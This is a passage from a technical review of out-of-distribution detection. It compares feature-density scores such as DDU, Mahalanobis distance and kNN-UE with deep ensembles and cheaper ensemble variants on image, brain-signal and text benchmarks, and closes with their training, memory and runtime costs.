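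| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.813 | 0.873 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.798 | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.816 |

After training on CIFAR-10, the density and the ensemble performed nearly equally. After training on CIFAR-100, the density was clearly better at detecting house numbers. On Tiny ImageNet, the ensemble's entropy did even worse than a single network's, although the ensemble classified familiar images more accurately (81.1% against 77.9%). The density's advantage on CIFAR-100 does not hold for every architecture, since density, ensemble entropy and disagreement all scored about 0.83 on Tiny ImageNet with a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

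Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-O, this time with ensembles of three.

| Network | Softmax entropy | DDU density | Ensemble entropy | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.512 | 0.555 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.504 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.580 |
| VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.519 | 0.566 |

Softmax entropy performed close to chance, as expected, because the images were chosen for a classifier's confidence in them. Density did best for the two residual networks and disagreement for VGG-16, which has no residual connections, but none of the scores would make a dependable detector.

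### Ambiguous images in the pool

The datasets above contain few ambiguous images, which helps predictive entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that entropy measures epistemic uncertainty well if aleatoric uncertainty is already known to be low. In their active learning experiments on ordinary MNIST, density needed 160 labelled images to reach 90% accuracy. An ensemble of three needed 185 with entropy and 155 with disagreement, and a single network's softmax entropy needed 245. When most of the pool was ambiguous digits, density and disagreement both did better than the ensemble's entropy, and the gap widened with more labels.

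They also prove that a single network's entropy can rank images in the opposite order to an ensemble's disagreement. Suppose an ensemble has the same predictive entropy for two images, but its members disagree more about one of them. Predictive entropy is the sum of disagreement and average member entropy, so the average member entropy must be lower for the image with more disagreement. At least one member is therefore more confident about that image, and someone using that member alone would trust it more than the other image, despite the ensemble's greater disagreement about it.

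### Newer comparisons

*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) compares a newer density method with ensembles on CIFAR-10. Evidential deep learning trains a network to output a pseudo-count for each class, as if it had seen that many examples. The density method uses the density of an image's features to offset the classifier's confidence. Its AUROC was 0.966 on house numbers, compared with 0.963 for a deep ensemble, and 0.900 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.907. The ensemble was also more accurate on familiar images. All three differences were in the same direction as with Wide-ResNet.

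Results on brain signals were very different. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that infer a movement from electrical activity on the scalp. Each dataset had four classes, such as left hand, right hand, feet and rest. For each person, they trained a convolutional network on three classes and tested whether its uncertainty distinguished the fourth from those three. The table gives the median AUROC over people and left-out classes.

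| Score | 9 people, imagined movements | 12 people, real movements | 62 people, imagined movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Deep ensemble, five networks | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 predictions | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Distance to nearest features | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| DDU density | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |

DDU was close to chance on all three datasets and significantly worse than every other method in the table. The ensemble was not significantly better than softmax, though Mulder and colleagues recommend it alongside dropout. Dropout averaged ten times as many predictions as the ensemble, which may explain part of its lead.

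They attribute the weak results to noise in brain signals, which makes the classifier uncertain even about familiar movements. That explains the poor softmax scores better than it explains the density's failure, because the density should not depend on class uncertainty. On the real movements, the classifier separated the known classes well, with an average AUROC of 0.958, but the density's median AUROC for detecting the unseen movement was 0.504. The middle half of its AUROCs spanned 0.39, so for many combinations of person and class, the density must have rated the unseen movement as more familiar than the known ones.

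A shortage of data may have contributed, since the two smaller datasets had only about 90 to 110 training examples per class for each person. But the density did no better on the largest dataset, which had about 340. The networks also lacked much of DDU's protection against feature collapse, because Mulder and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to only one layer near the end. The test shows that adding a density to an existing network can fail badly, but not how well the full DDU design works.

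Small training sets also affected image classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* compares single networks with Bayesian ones. A Bayesian network stores a distribution over each weight, and the researchers drew 500 sets of weights from it and averaged the predictions. The sampled networks are not trained independently, so they are only a rough substitute for a deep ensemble. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four unfamiliar datasets.

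| Training images | Single network, softmax entropy | Single network, distance between logits | Bayesian network, predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from MNIST | 0.468 | 0.860 | 0.858 |
| 1,000 from MNIST | 0.733 | 0.854 | 0.918 |
| 5,000 from MNIST | 0.794 | 0.922 | 0.956 |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | 0.905 | 0.818 | 0.912 |

With 500 training digits, the distance to the k-th nearest training image in logit space detected unfamiliar inputs as well as averaging many networks did, and both were far better than softmax entropy. With more digits, averaging did better than the distance, partly because the Bayesian network was a better classifier. With 1,000 digits, it was 95.2% accurate and the single network 88.3%. On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, softmax entropy was already good and the distance did worse.

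*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensembles of five networks quantified uncertainty little better than a single model when making predictions about the nodes of a graph. This was true with and without a shift in the data. The paper created the shift in two datasets by splitting their nodes according to the local structure of the graph around them.

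### Why the ranking changes

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for regularities behind such differences. They compared 22 scores, including Mahalanobis distances but no ensembles, on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training set, measured with CLIP. A dataset's group could therefore change with the training set, and house numbers were in the middle group for CIFAR but the far group for Tiny ImageNet.

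For VGG-13, scores computed from the logits did best on near datasets. On far datasets, the best scores compared an image's features with typical features of each class, with decision boundaries or with neighbouring training images. This makes sense because an image from a closely related class tends to have much the same features as familiar images but may still leave the classifier unsure between two labels.

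Densities also do poorly on near data in lung scans. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) fitted a single Gaussian to a network's features and found that the resulting Mahalanobis distance was ineffective at detecting near unfamiliar scans. A random forest that used the same features but was also trained on examples of unfamiliar scans did better, so the features contained useful information that the Mahalanobis distance did not capture.

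The detection scores ranked differently on the vision transformers than on VGG-13. The best scores on the transformers mostly measured how poorly the main directions of the training features could reconstruct a new feature vector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate this to neural collapse, in which the features of each class contract towards their mean and the means line up with the last layer's weights. (Feature collapse is a different effect, which concerns unfamiliar images.) VGG-13 scored 0.03 to 0.13 on a measure of misalignment between means and weights, and the transformers scored 0.85 to 1.27. Comparing an image with a class mean works best when the class is tightly packed around that mean. But the transformers were also pretrained and VGG-13 was not, so either architecture or pretraining could explain the difference.

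The number of classes also affects how detectors compare. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that the highest softmax probability and the highest logit often detect unfamiliar images about equally well on CIFAR-10, but the highest logit can be much better on ImageNet. Dividing features by their length improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons with VGG-13 and 61% with transformers, but rarely made it one of the best scores. On ImageNet, the normalised distance was the best score in 34% of comparisons and the unnormalised distance in 6%. Rankings from a ten-class dataset may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a detector for a dataset with a thousand classes.

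They also tried to use eight measures of neural collapse to predict which scores would suit a new network. A model fitted to VGG-13 recommended about eight of the 22 scores for each ResNet-18. They measured how much worse the best recommended score was than the best of all 22. This gap was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the best single fixed score.

That comparison favors the predictions, because it sets the best of about eight shortlisted scores against a single fixed score. Someone deploying a detector would still have to choose from the shortlist without knowing which score is best. A random shortlist of the same size is a fairer baseline. On near datasets, the gap was 2.08 for the fixed score, 1.46 for the random shortlist and 0.93 for the predicted one. The measures of collapse help between these two convolutional architectures, but on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers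 the predictions did about as well as random shortlists.

### Language models

Texts vary in length, so a density method needs a rule for turning them into vectors. In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) used activations from the last layer of DeBERTa, a pretrained language model. To classify a whole text, they used the vector at a special marker that represents the text. To label each word as part of a name or not, they used the vector at the start of that word.

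Their method, kNN-UE, finds the K nearest training vectors and multiplies all the logits by

W = (α/K) Σₖ exp(−dₖ/τ) + λ(S/K + b)

Here dₖ is the distance to the k-th neighbour, and S is the number of neighbours with the predicted label. The constants α, τ, λ and b come from a validation set. The method uses the neighbours' labels as well as density information, because a prediction can be doubtful even in a dense region if nearby training examples have other labels.

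A classifier trained to tell positive from negative film reviews was tested on film and restaurant reviews. The table gives the expected calibration error.

| Method | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.42% | 4.69% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.28% | 4.33% |
| Mahalanobis distance with spectral normalisation | 4.45% | 5.32% |
| Density-Softmax | 4.23% | 4.99% |
| kNN-UE without labels | 1.33% | 2.23% |
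| kNN-UE | 0.95% | 1.45% |

Density-Softmax made little difference to calibration here, although it had substantially reduced calibration error on corrupted photographs. The nearest-neighbour methods improved calibration far more. All six methods separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.980 and 0.987. Hashimoto and colleagues also report that kNN-UE improved the detection of restaurant reviews as unfamiliar, but they compared it with dropout rather than a deep ensemble.

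The formula does not always reduce confidence far from the training data. Suppose α and λ are 0.5, τ is 1 and b is 0.1. If three neighbours are all at a distance of 1 and share the predicted label, W is 0.73. If only one shares it, W falls to 0.40. If the neighbours are extremely far away but all share the label, W is still 0.55. An input unlike anything in training can therefore keep more confidence than a familiar one whose neighbours have mixed labels, so the score is better suited to judging whether to trust an answer than to detecting unfamiliar inputs.

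For generated text, a density could score each token's activations separately or average them into one vector. Averaging can hide a problem at a single token. If one token out of 50 has a log density 100 below normal, the average log density falls by only 2. Scoring tokens separately keeps the low score visible but requires a rule for combining the scores. Ensembles are also harder to use on generated text, because two models may disagree about the next word when either word would be correct.

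Li and colleagues tested softmax uncertainty on BART, a language model they trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, the uncertainty test also accepted over 95% of examples from SNLI and over 92% from QNLI, two other datasets of sentence pairs. Random scores would have done about as well. SNLI uses the same three labels, so its examples are a variation on the task BART was trained for. Accepting them is a fault only if the detector is meant to flag any change in the source.

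### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues argue that such failures have a common cause. A feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and an uncertainty-based detector measures whether the classifier's prediction is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. They conclude that better scores cannot fix the problem, because training a classifier only to separate known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.

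To test feature-based detectors, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with them, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on difficult datasets. The remaining error, which they call irreducible, shrank slowly as networks got larger, but was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD for the largest, a vision transformer pretrained on images from the internet.

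They also found that even when features differ, choosing the most useful directions required unfamiliar images. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to those directions raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier improved the plain Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 VGG-13 comparisons by keeping only the main directions of the familiar data. Some irrelevant variation can therefore be removed without unfamiliar examples, though the distance was still not among the best-performing scores.

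Li and colleagues tested uncertainty-based detectors on 14 ImageNet models, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. Detectors using the usual softmax and logit scores accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average. Photographs of striped textures did not get higher uncertainty scores than ordinary ImageNet photographs.

They extend the argument to ensembles by arguing that unlimited familiar data would eliminate epistemic uncertainty about the model's weights, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In an experiment, they fitted a Bayesian last layer to fixed ResNet-18 features for three classes. As the training set grew, the distribution over the weights narrowed and detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single network.

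The argument also applies to densities, because the optimal score is the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar one, and a familiar density provides only the denominator. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring by the true familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model whose mean is very far below 0 gives 0.921, because it ranks larger inputs as less familiar. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that, for features from an ImageNet ResNet-50, replacing the fitted covariances step by step with the identity matrix made the density fit familiar images worse but steadily improved detection.

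### Testing the argument on the four cases

The argument is strongest for unseen classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The network had never been trained to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. An ensemble of such networks might do better if its members had learned different features of cats, but their training does not ensure this.

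When an image of a known class has been altered, as with a blurred photograph or a scan from another hospital, Li and colleagues would often prefer a classifier that handles it to a detector that rejects it. Training a network to detect unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at classifying these images. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a set of outlier images, it became better at detecting most unseen classes, but its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%. Feature distance is a poor guide to reliability on altered images, as the earlier tests on street scenes showed.

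The active learning experiments showed that ambiguous images are a problem for entropy, but much less so for feature density and disagreement. The objection that a score confuses label uncertainty with unfamiliarity therefore applies to entropy in particular.

Adversarial examples can defeat both feature-density and confidence scores. If a small change gives a picture of a cat the features of a typical truck, its feature density is high and the classifier is confident. Separately trained networks may still disagree about the picture if the attack does not fool all of them. Li and colleagues do not base their argument on this case, but it fits their claim that neither typical features nor a confident label shows that an input is familiar.

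The error they call irreducible comes from a linear classifier on penultimate features. A nonlinear detector could separate groups that a linear one cannot, and earlier layers may retain information that the penultimate layer discards. Their result is good evidence that common detectors lack useful information, but it does not set a limit for every method that uses activations.

The argument from unlimited data assumes that familiar data eventually determine all the weights. In the earlier example, two variables were always equal in training, so no amount of such data can determine how to weight each one, and the networks may still disagree at (1, −1). The experiment with a Bayesian last layer avoided this situation by keeping the features fixed and fitting only a linear classifier. Adding familiar data therefore does not necessarily remove disagreement in deep ensembles, though they can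 lose it for other reasons.

In the Gaussian example, the wrong model does well only when unfamiliar inputs come from one side. If their mean is −2 instead of 2, its AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.079, whereas the true density still gives 0.855. The density of familiar inputs is therefore a safer score when we don't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, though it may do worse than a model that happens to suit one kind, as a detector tuned on that kind would.

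Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from another distribution, but this also requires an assumption about that distribution. Their own experiment shows the difficulty. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and it recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice. Every detector needs such an assumption, whether it comes from example images or from the choice of score. The criticism by Li and colleagues is a reason to state the assumption and test it on the inputs expected in use. An imperfect score can still be useful, because it can rank many unfamiliar inputs correctly without measuring unfamiliarity itself.

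### Combining the two tools

If densities and ensembles make different mistakes, combining them might help. Li and colleagues tested a simple combination within one network, adding the standardised Mahalanobis distance to the standardised softmax score. This improved the detection of textures for some models but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Adding the scores cannot help detect an unfamiliar image that has typical features and a confident prediction.

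*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* comes closer to combining the two tools. It averages the logits for each training image and the new image over 500 sampled networks, then measures distances between the averaged vectors. Logits can be averaged because each position stands for the same class in every network. Averaging hidden features from independently trained networks would make little sense, because units in the same position need not correspond.

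Suppose two networks give a new image the logits (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their average is (2, 2), which is 2.8 units from a familiar image with average logits of (4, 0). The disagreement has moved the average to an unusual position, which a distance measure can detect. However, an ambiguous image that gets (2, 2) from both networks has the same average, so the average alone does not show whether the networks disagreed.

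One version of the score also takes account of classes:

s(x) = d(x) + min over c of d_c(x) − average of d_c(x) over the other classes

Here d(x) is the distance to the k-th nearest training image of any class, and d_c(x) is the distance to the k-th nearest image of class c. The score is low for an image close to one class and far from the rest, and higher for an image about equally far from all classes. The table shows how averaging the logits and adding the class terms, separately and together, affect the AUROC averaged over four unfamiliar datasets.

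| Score | MNIST, 1,000 training images | CIFAR-10, 5,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, single network | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Distance, averaged logits | 0.865 | 0.813 |
| Distance with class terms, single network | 0.870 | 0.903 |
| Distance with class terms, averaged logits | 0.938 | 0.909 |

On MNIST, each change alone helped only a little, but together they raised the AUROC by 0.084. On CIFAR-10, the class terms accounted for almost all of the improvement. Using the largest averaged logit as the score, without distances, gave an AUROC of 0.935 on MNIST and 0.926 on CIFAR-10. Averaging the networks and choosing a better score than entropy was therefore enough to get most of the combination's benefit.

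## What each tool costs in training, memory and running time

An ensemble takes a lot of computation because it runs several networks. A density needs only one network, plus some computation that depends on the number of classes and activations and on the shape of the Gaussians. Counting operations, in units of one forward pass for one image, gives a reasonable first estimate for both.

### Passes through the network

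Training on an image takes a forward pass and a backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights, so a training step takes about three times as much computation per image as a forward pass alone. An ensemble of M networks multiplies the training computation, the memory for weights and the number of forward passes per prediction by M. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights and performs about 4.1 billion multiplications per ImageNet photograph. At 4 bytes per weight, one copy takes up 102 MB and five take up 512 MB.

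Adversarial training with FGSM adds a forward and backward pass on the altered image. The gradient that FGSM needs takes almost no extra computation, because the first backward pass already reaches the first layer. Each training step then takes six units of computation instead of three, so training five networks this way takes about ten times as much computation as training one ordinary network. Running them takes only five times as much, because predictions don't involve altered images. If an implementation computes the input gradient in a separate pass, each training step takes eight units, and training five networks takes about 13 times as much computation as training one ordinary network. Robust training with ten PGD steps takes about 23 units per training step for each network, nearly eight times as many as ordinary training.

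Training an ensemble on several machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. If one network trains in 20 hours, five networks with adversarial training need 200 machine-hours, or 40 hours on five machines. The members can train in parallel because they are independent, but adversarial training still doubles the time for each one because FGSM cannot alter an image until the first backward pass has finished. Five devices can also return a prediction in about the time one network takes, though this requires buying or renting all five. The same budget could instead go to a larger single network, which did as well as an ensemble in the tests by Abe and colleagues.

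### Storing and evaluating a density

Fitting a density takes one more forward pass of the training images through the finished network. If training made 90 passes over the data, each using three times the compute of a forward pass, the extra pass adds 1 to the equivalent of 270 forward passes, or less than 0.4%. A small sample of the images can be enough. For the normalised Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.825 with 1% of ImageNet's training images and 0.839 with all of them.

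Density models differ greatly in storage and in arithmetic per image. The table gives both for ImageNet, with 1,000 logits, 2,048 penultimate features and 4 bytes per number. The last row is the distance to the nearest training images, which has no parameters to fit but needs every stored feature vector.

| Model | Memory | Multiplications per image | Share of a ResNet-50 forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
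| Diagonal Gaussian per class, logits | 8 MB | 2 million | 0.05% |
| Shared covariance, features | 25 MB | 6 million | 0.15% |
| Full covariance per class, features | 17 GB | 4.2 billion | about 100% |
| All training features | 10 GB | 2.6 billion | 64% |

The 25 MB for the shared covariance consists of 17 MB for the matrix and 8 MB for the class means. The low operation count depends on a shortcut, because multiplying by the inverse covariance separately for each of 1,000 classes would take 4.2 billion multiplications. If we write Σ⁻¹ as AᵀA, the squared Mahalanobis distance becomes

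(z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ) = ‖Az − Aμᵢ‖²

The vectors Aμᵢ stay the same for every image, so the computer can store them. For a new image, it computes Az once and compares the result with the 1,000 stored vectors.

If each class has its own covariance, as in DDU, each class also has its own matrix A and the shortcut no longer works. Evaluating the density then takes about as much computation as running ResNet-50 a second time, and the matrices take up 33 times the memory of a five-network ensemble. Using the symmetry of the matrices halves both figures. ImageNet also has only about 1,280 training images per class, so a class's covariance matrix for 2,048 features can't be inverted without a correction. Projecting the features onto 256 dimensions first would solve both problems, and would require about 265 MB and 1.6% of the computation of a forward pass.

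Storing a full covariance matrix for each class takes relatively little memory when there are few classes. Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 640 penultimate features, so the ten matrices for CIFAR-10 hold 4.1 million numbers, compared with 36.5 million weights in the network. The hundred matrices for CIFAR-100 hold 41 million numbers, more than the network itself.

### Costs outside the count

Spectral normalisation adds little arithmetic to a training step. One power iteration uses each weight twice per update, while training on a batch of 128 images uses each weight at least 384 times. The larger drawback is that the method has to be applied during training, so anyone with a trained network must retrain it to get the full DDU design. Any later change to the weights also means fitting the density again.

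Bui and Liu report that Density-Softmax, which uses a gradient penalty, takes longer to train and needs more memory than an ordinary network, though it trained faster than a deep ensemble on an NVIDIA A100. Its second and third stages send no gradients through the feature layers, so they can run on an existing network, where they still provide most of the gain in calibration.

Some detectors also use gradients at test time. The version of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector that alters its inputs needs a forward pass, a backward pass to the input and a second forward pass. This takes about three units, as much as an ensemble of three networks, not counting the covariances for several layers.

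Access to a network and its training data can matter more than the amount of computation. Using an activation density requires the network's activations and at least a sample of its training data, and a company that only buys predictions from another firm usually cannot get these. Scoring an input with an ensemble requires only the members' predicted probabilities, but building the ensemble requires the full training set and the means to train more networks.

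### Measured times

Bui and Liu timed predictions on an NVIDIA RTX A5000. The table shows times relative to that of one ordinary network. Judging by the weight counts, the deep ensembles had four members.

| Method | Weights, Wide-ResNet (CIFAR-10) | Relative time | Weights, ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 36.5 million | 1 | 25.6 million | 1 |
| Density-Softmax | 36.6 million | 1.005 | 25.9 million | 1.0003 |
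| SNGP | 37.5 million | 1.77 | 26.6 million | 2.02 |
| DDU | 37.6 million | 1.84 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 146.0 million | 2.93 | 102.4 million | 2.34 |

The ratios are more informative than the reported times. The reported 518 milliseconds per image for the single Wide-ResNet is implausibly long for one small CIFAR image on this hardware, and may be the time for a whole batch. The four networks took less than four times as long as one, probably because of fixed overheads or because the graphics card ran part of the work in parallel.

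DDU's extra 84% in running time probably comes from its implementation, because the arithmetic of its density is too small to explain it. Ten Gaussians over 640 features take about 4 million multiplications, compared with roughly 5 billion for the network. The running time ratio was also 1.84 on CIFAR-100, where the density has ten times as many Gaussians. The software may, for example, have recomputed the spectral normalisation for every prediction instead of building it into the weights after training. The weight count for DDU seems to omit the Gaussians, since it is 37.6 million for both datasets.

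Yang and colleagues measured the scoring step alone, after the forward pass, on an NVIDIA A6000. They used ResNet-50 features and about 1% of ImageNet's training images.

| Score | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence or energy | under 0.001 ms | none |
| CORE | under 0.001 ms | 8 MB |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 0.01 ms | 32 MB |
| Distance to nearest features | 0.34 ms | 105 MB |

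The 32 MB for the Mahalanobis distance is the size of the covariance matrix alone, at 8 bytes per number. CORE needs so little computation because it compares an image with only one stored direction, that of the predicted class. With the full training set, the nearest-neighbour distance would need a hundred times the memory and, for an exact search, a hundred times the arithmetic. Storing fewer images reduces both but can ruin the score. With a vision transformer, keeping only 1% of the images lowered the nearest-neighbour distance's average AUROC from 0.778 to 0.448, while CORE lost less than 0.01.

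### Ensembles that share most of their weights

BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, stores one full weight matrix W per layer and gives each member i two short vectors, rᵢ and sᵢ. The member's weights are

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, so rᵢ rescales the rows of W and sᵢ its columns. A layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs has about 2 million weights, but each extra member adds only 3,048 numbers.

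This saves memory but hardly any computation. A member's output is

Wᵢx = rᵢ ∘ W(sᵢ ∘ x)

and the large multiplication by W has to run again for every member, because sᵢ changes its input. The software can process all members in one batch, which looks like a single forward pass but contains M times the work. In Bui and Liu's measurements, BatchEnsemble needed 2.89 times as long as one network on CIFAR-10 and 2.32 times as long on ImageNet, almost the same as the deep ensemble.

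The shared matrix also limits how much members can differ. In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, if three of one member's four weights are double another member's, the fourth must be double too. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weights BatchEnsemble can reach form a set of measure zero among those available to independent networks. Such a set could still contain networks that behave very differently, so the proof alone does not show that the members will agree.

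The experiments show this for small networks. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, with four members or predictions for each method and an RTX A5000. The calibration error in the table is for familiar images, and the last two columns are for images of house numbers.

| Method | Weights | Training time | Calibration error | Disagreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 11.2 million | 15 min | 0.034 | – | 0.893 |
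| Monte Carlo dropout | 11.2 million | 18 min | 0.021 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 11.2 million | 61 min | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 44.7 million | 75 min | 0.007 | 0.277 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble took four times as long to train as one network and produced almost the same results. Training was slow because each batch contained four copies of every image, one per member. Splitting the batch among the members would avoid the extra work, but each member would train on only a quarter of the images at each step.

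Zamyatin and colleagues also trained small fully connected networks on MNIST. The BatchEnsemble members gave nearly identical predictions on digits, corrupted digits and clothing, and the cosine similarity of their weights was close to 1. In the CIFAR-10 network, rescaling the individual weights of each convolution filter, rather than whole channels, raised disagreement on house numbers from 0.010 to 0.043 but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 93.1%.

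The original BatchEnsemble results were better, but came from larger networks that trained for 250 to 375 epochs. Bui and Liu's results for Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 suggest that size matters for calibration. On corrupted images, the calibration error was 0.239 for one network, 0.149 for BatchEnsemble and 0.138 for the deep ensemble. Detection of house numbers did not improve in the same way, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.882, 0.870 and 0.888 respectively. BatchEnsemble can therefore improve a larger network's probabilities, but there is little sign that it provides the disagreement that ensembles are used for.

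MIMO (multi-input multi-output) shares weights by training one network to classify several images at once. At test time, it gives the network several copies of the same image and averages the answers. All the answers come from one forward pass, which saves computation. On ImageNet, Bui and Liu found that MIMO took 1.22 times as long as a single network. Its accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 76.2% for a single network and 77.9% for the deep ensemble, but its calibration on corrupted images was no better than a single network's.

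### Several last layers on one network

A last-layer ensemble runs one set of feature layers once and feeds the result to several final layers, or heads, which saves both memory and computation compared with an ensemble of full networks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each head has about 2 million weights. Thirty-two heads take up 262 MB and add 1.6% to the arithmetic of a forward pass.

Keeping the heads different is difficult. Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, attribute the heads' similarity to gradients shared through the feature layers. But those layers were frozen in most of their experiments, so a simpler explanation is that the loss of a linear layer on fixed features is convex and has no separate minima for heads with different random starts to reach.

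One remedy is to push the heads' weight vectors towards right angles. This makes the weights different but has much less effect on the predictions, because weights can differ in directions along which familiar features hardly vary. Gillis and Spadon therefore give each head a short intermediate vector and penalise correlations between the entries of these vectors:

Ω = (1/KD) ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²

Here K is the number of heads, D the length of each vector and N the number of images. Each row of Z lists the KD entries for one image, with each entry's average subtracted, and the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. The penalty is zero if every entry has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. For example, with two heads and D = 1, two entries with a variance of 1 give a penalty of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

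One experiment compared ten heads with ten separate networks, using a small convolutional network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes. The variance is of the members' predicted probabilities on familiar images, and the AUROC is for detecting images from the other five classes.

| Method | Variance (thousandths) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | – | 0.119 | 0.623 |
| Ten heads, weights at right angles | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.644 |
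| Ten heads, covariance penalty | 9.3 | 0.090 | 0.591 |
| Ten networks | 22.1 | 0.035 | 0.666 |

Gillis and Spadon say this recovers much of a deep ensemble's diversity and calibration with only one set of feature layers. The variance reached 42% of the ensemble's, but the calibration error fell by only about a third as much as with ten networks. Detection was worse than with a single network, so the extra disagreement did not help identify unfamiliar images.

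They argue that the penalty's benefit for detection depends on good features. On a stronger ResNet-18, the penalty did improve detection over the other last-layer ensembles. The penalized ensemble's AUROC was 0.858 on near datasets and 0.912 on far ones, about the same as the network's ordinary softmax confidence (0.859 and 0.909). Thirty-two heads thus brought no clear gain over a score the network already produces. The heads also offer no protection against feature collapse, because they all receive the same features.

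### Distillation and staged ensembles

Distillation reduces the computation an ensemble needs for prediction but adds to its training. After training the ensemble, one trains a single student network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities, and only the student makes predictions. With five members, training takes at least six times as much computation as it does for one network. If random changes to the images require recomputing the five members' predictions at every step, each of the student's steps takes eight units of computation and the total rises to nearly eight times that of one network.

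The averaged probabilities don't show how much the ensemble's members disagreed. A variant called ensemble distribution distillation preserves this information by training the student to predict the distribution of the members' answers. Either way, the student learns to match the ensemble only on the images used for distillation, and its training doesn't ensure a match on unfamiliar ones. Bui and Liu write that distilled models are still less reliable than deep ensembles.

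A staged ensemble keeps all its members but runs most of them only on doubtful inputs. If the first network passes on a fraction q of the images, the average number of forward passes is

1 + (M − 1)q

With five members, if the first is unsure about a fraction q = 0.1 of images and passes them to the other four, the average is 1.4 forward passes per image instead of 5. Training and storage requirements stay the same, and doubtful images take longer because the other members start only after the first has finished.

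The other members run only when the first network is uncertain, so their disagreement cannot help detect an unfamiliar image that the first network classifies confidently. Mukhoti and colleagues proved that one network's entropy can rank images in the opposite order to the ensemble's disagreement, so the skipped images may be ones on which the members would disagree strongly. Using a feature density to choose when to run the other members would catch some of these images with little extra computation. Suppose that 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and the density flags 90% of them, along with 5% of familiar inputs. Then the other four members run on 5.9% of inputs, and the average is 1.23 forward passes per input. The remaining 10% of unfamiliar inputs are still processed by only one network.

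### Costs side by side

The table applies these counts to ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The training and prediction figures are relative to one ordinary network, and the memory figures include the network's own 102 MB.

| Tool | Training | Memory | Prediction | What the price buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 102 MB | 1 | A basic ranking of inputs |
| Diagonal Gaussians on logits | 1.004 | 110 MB | 1.0005 | Confidence relative to each class's training logits |
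| Shared covariance on features | 1.004 | 127 MB | 1.0015 | A separate unfamiliarity score, with unchanged predictions |
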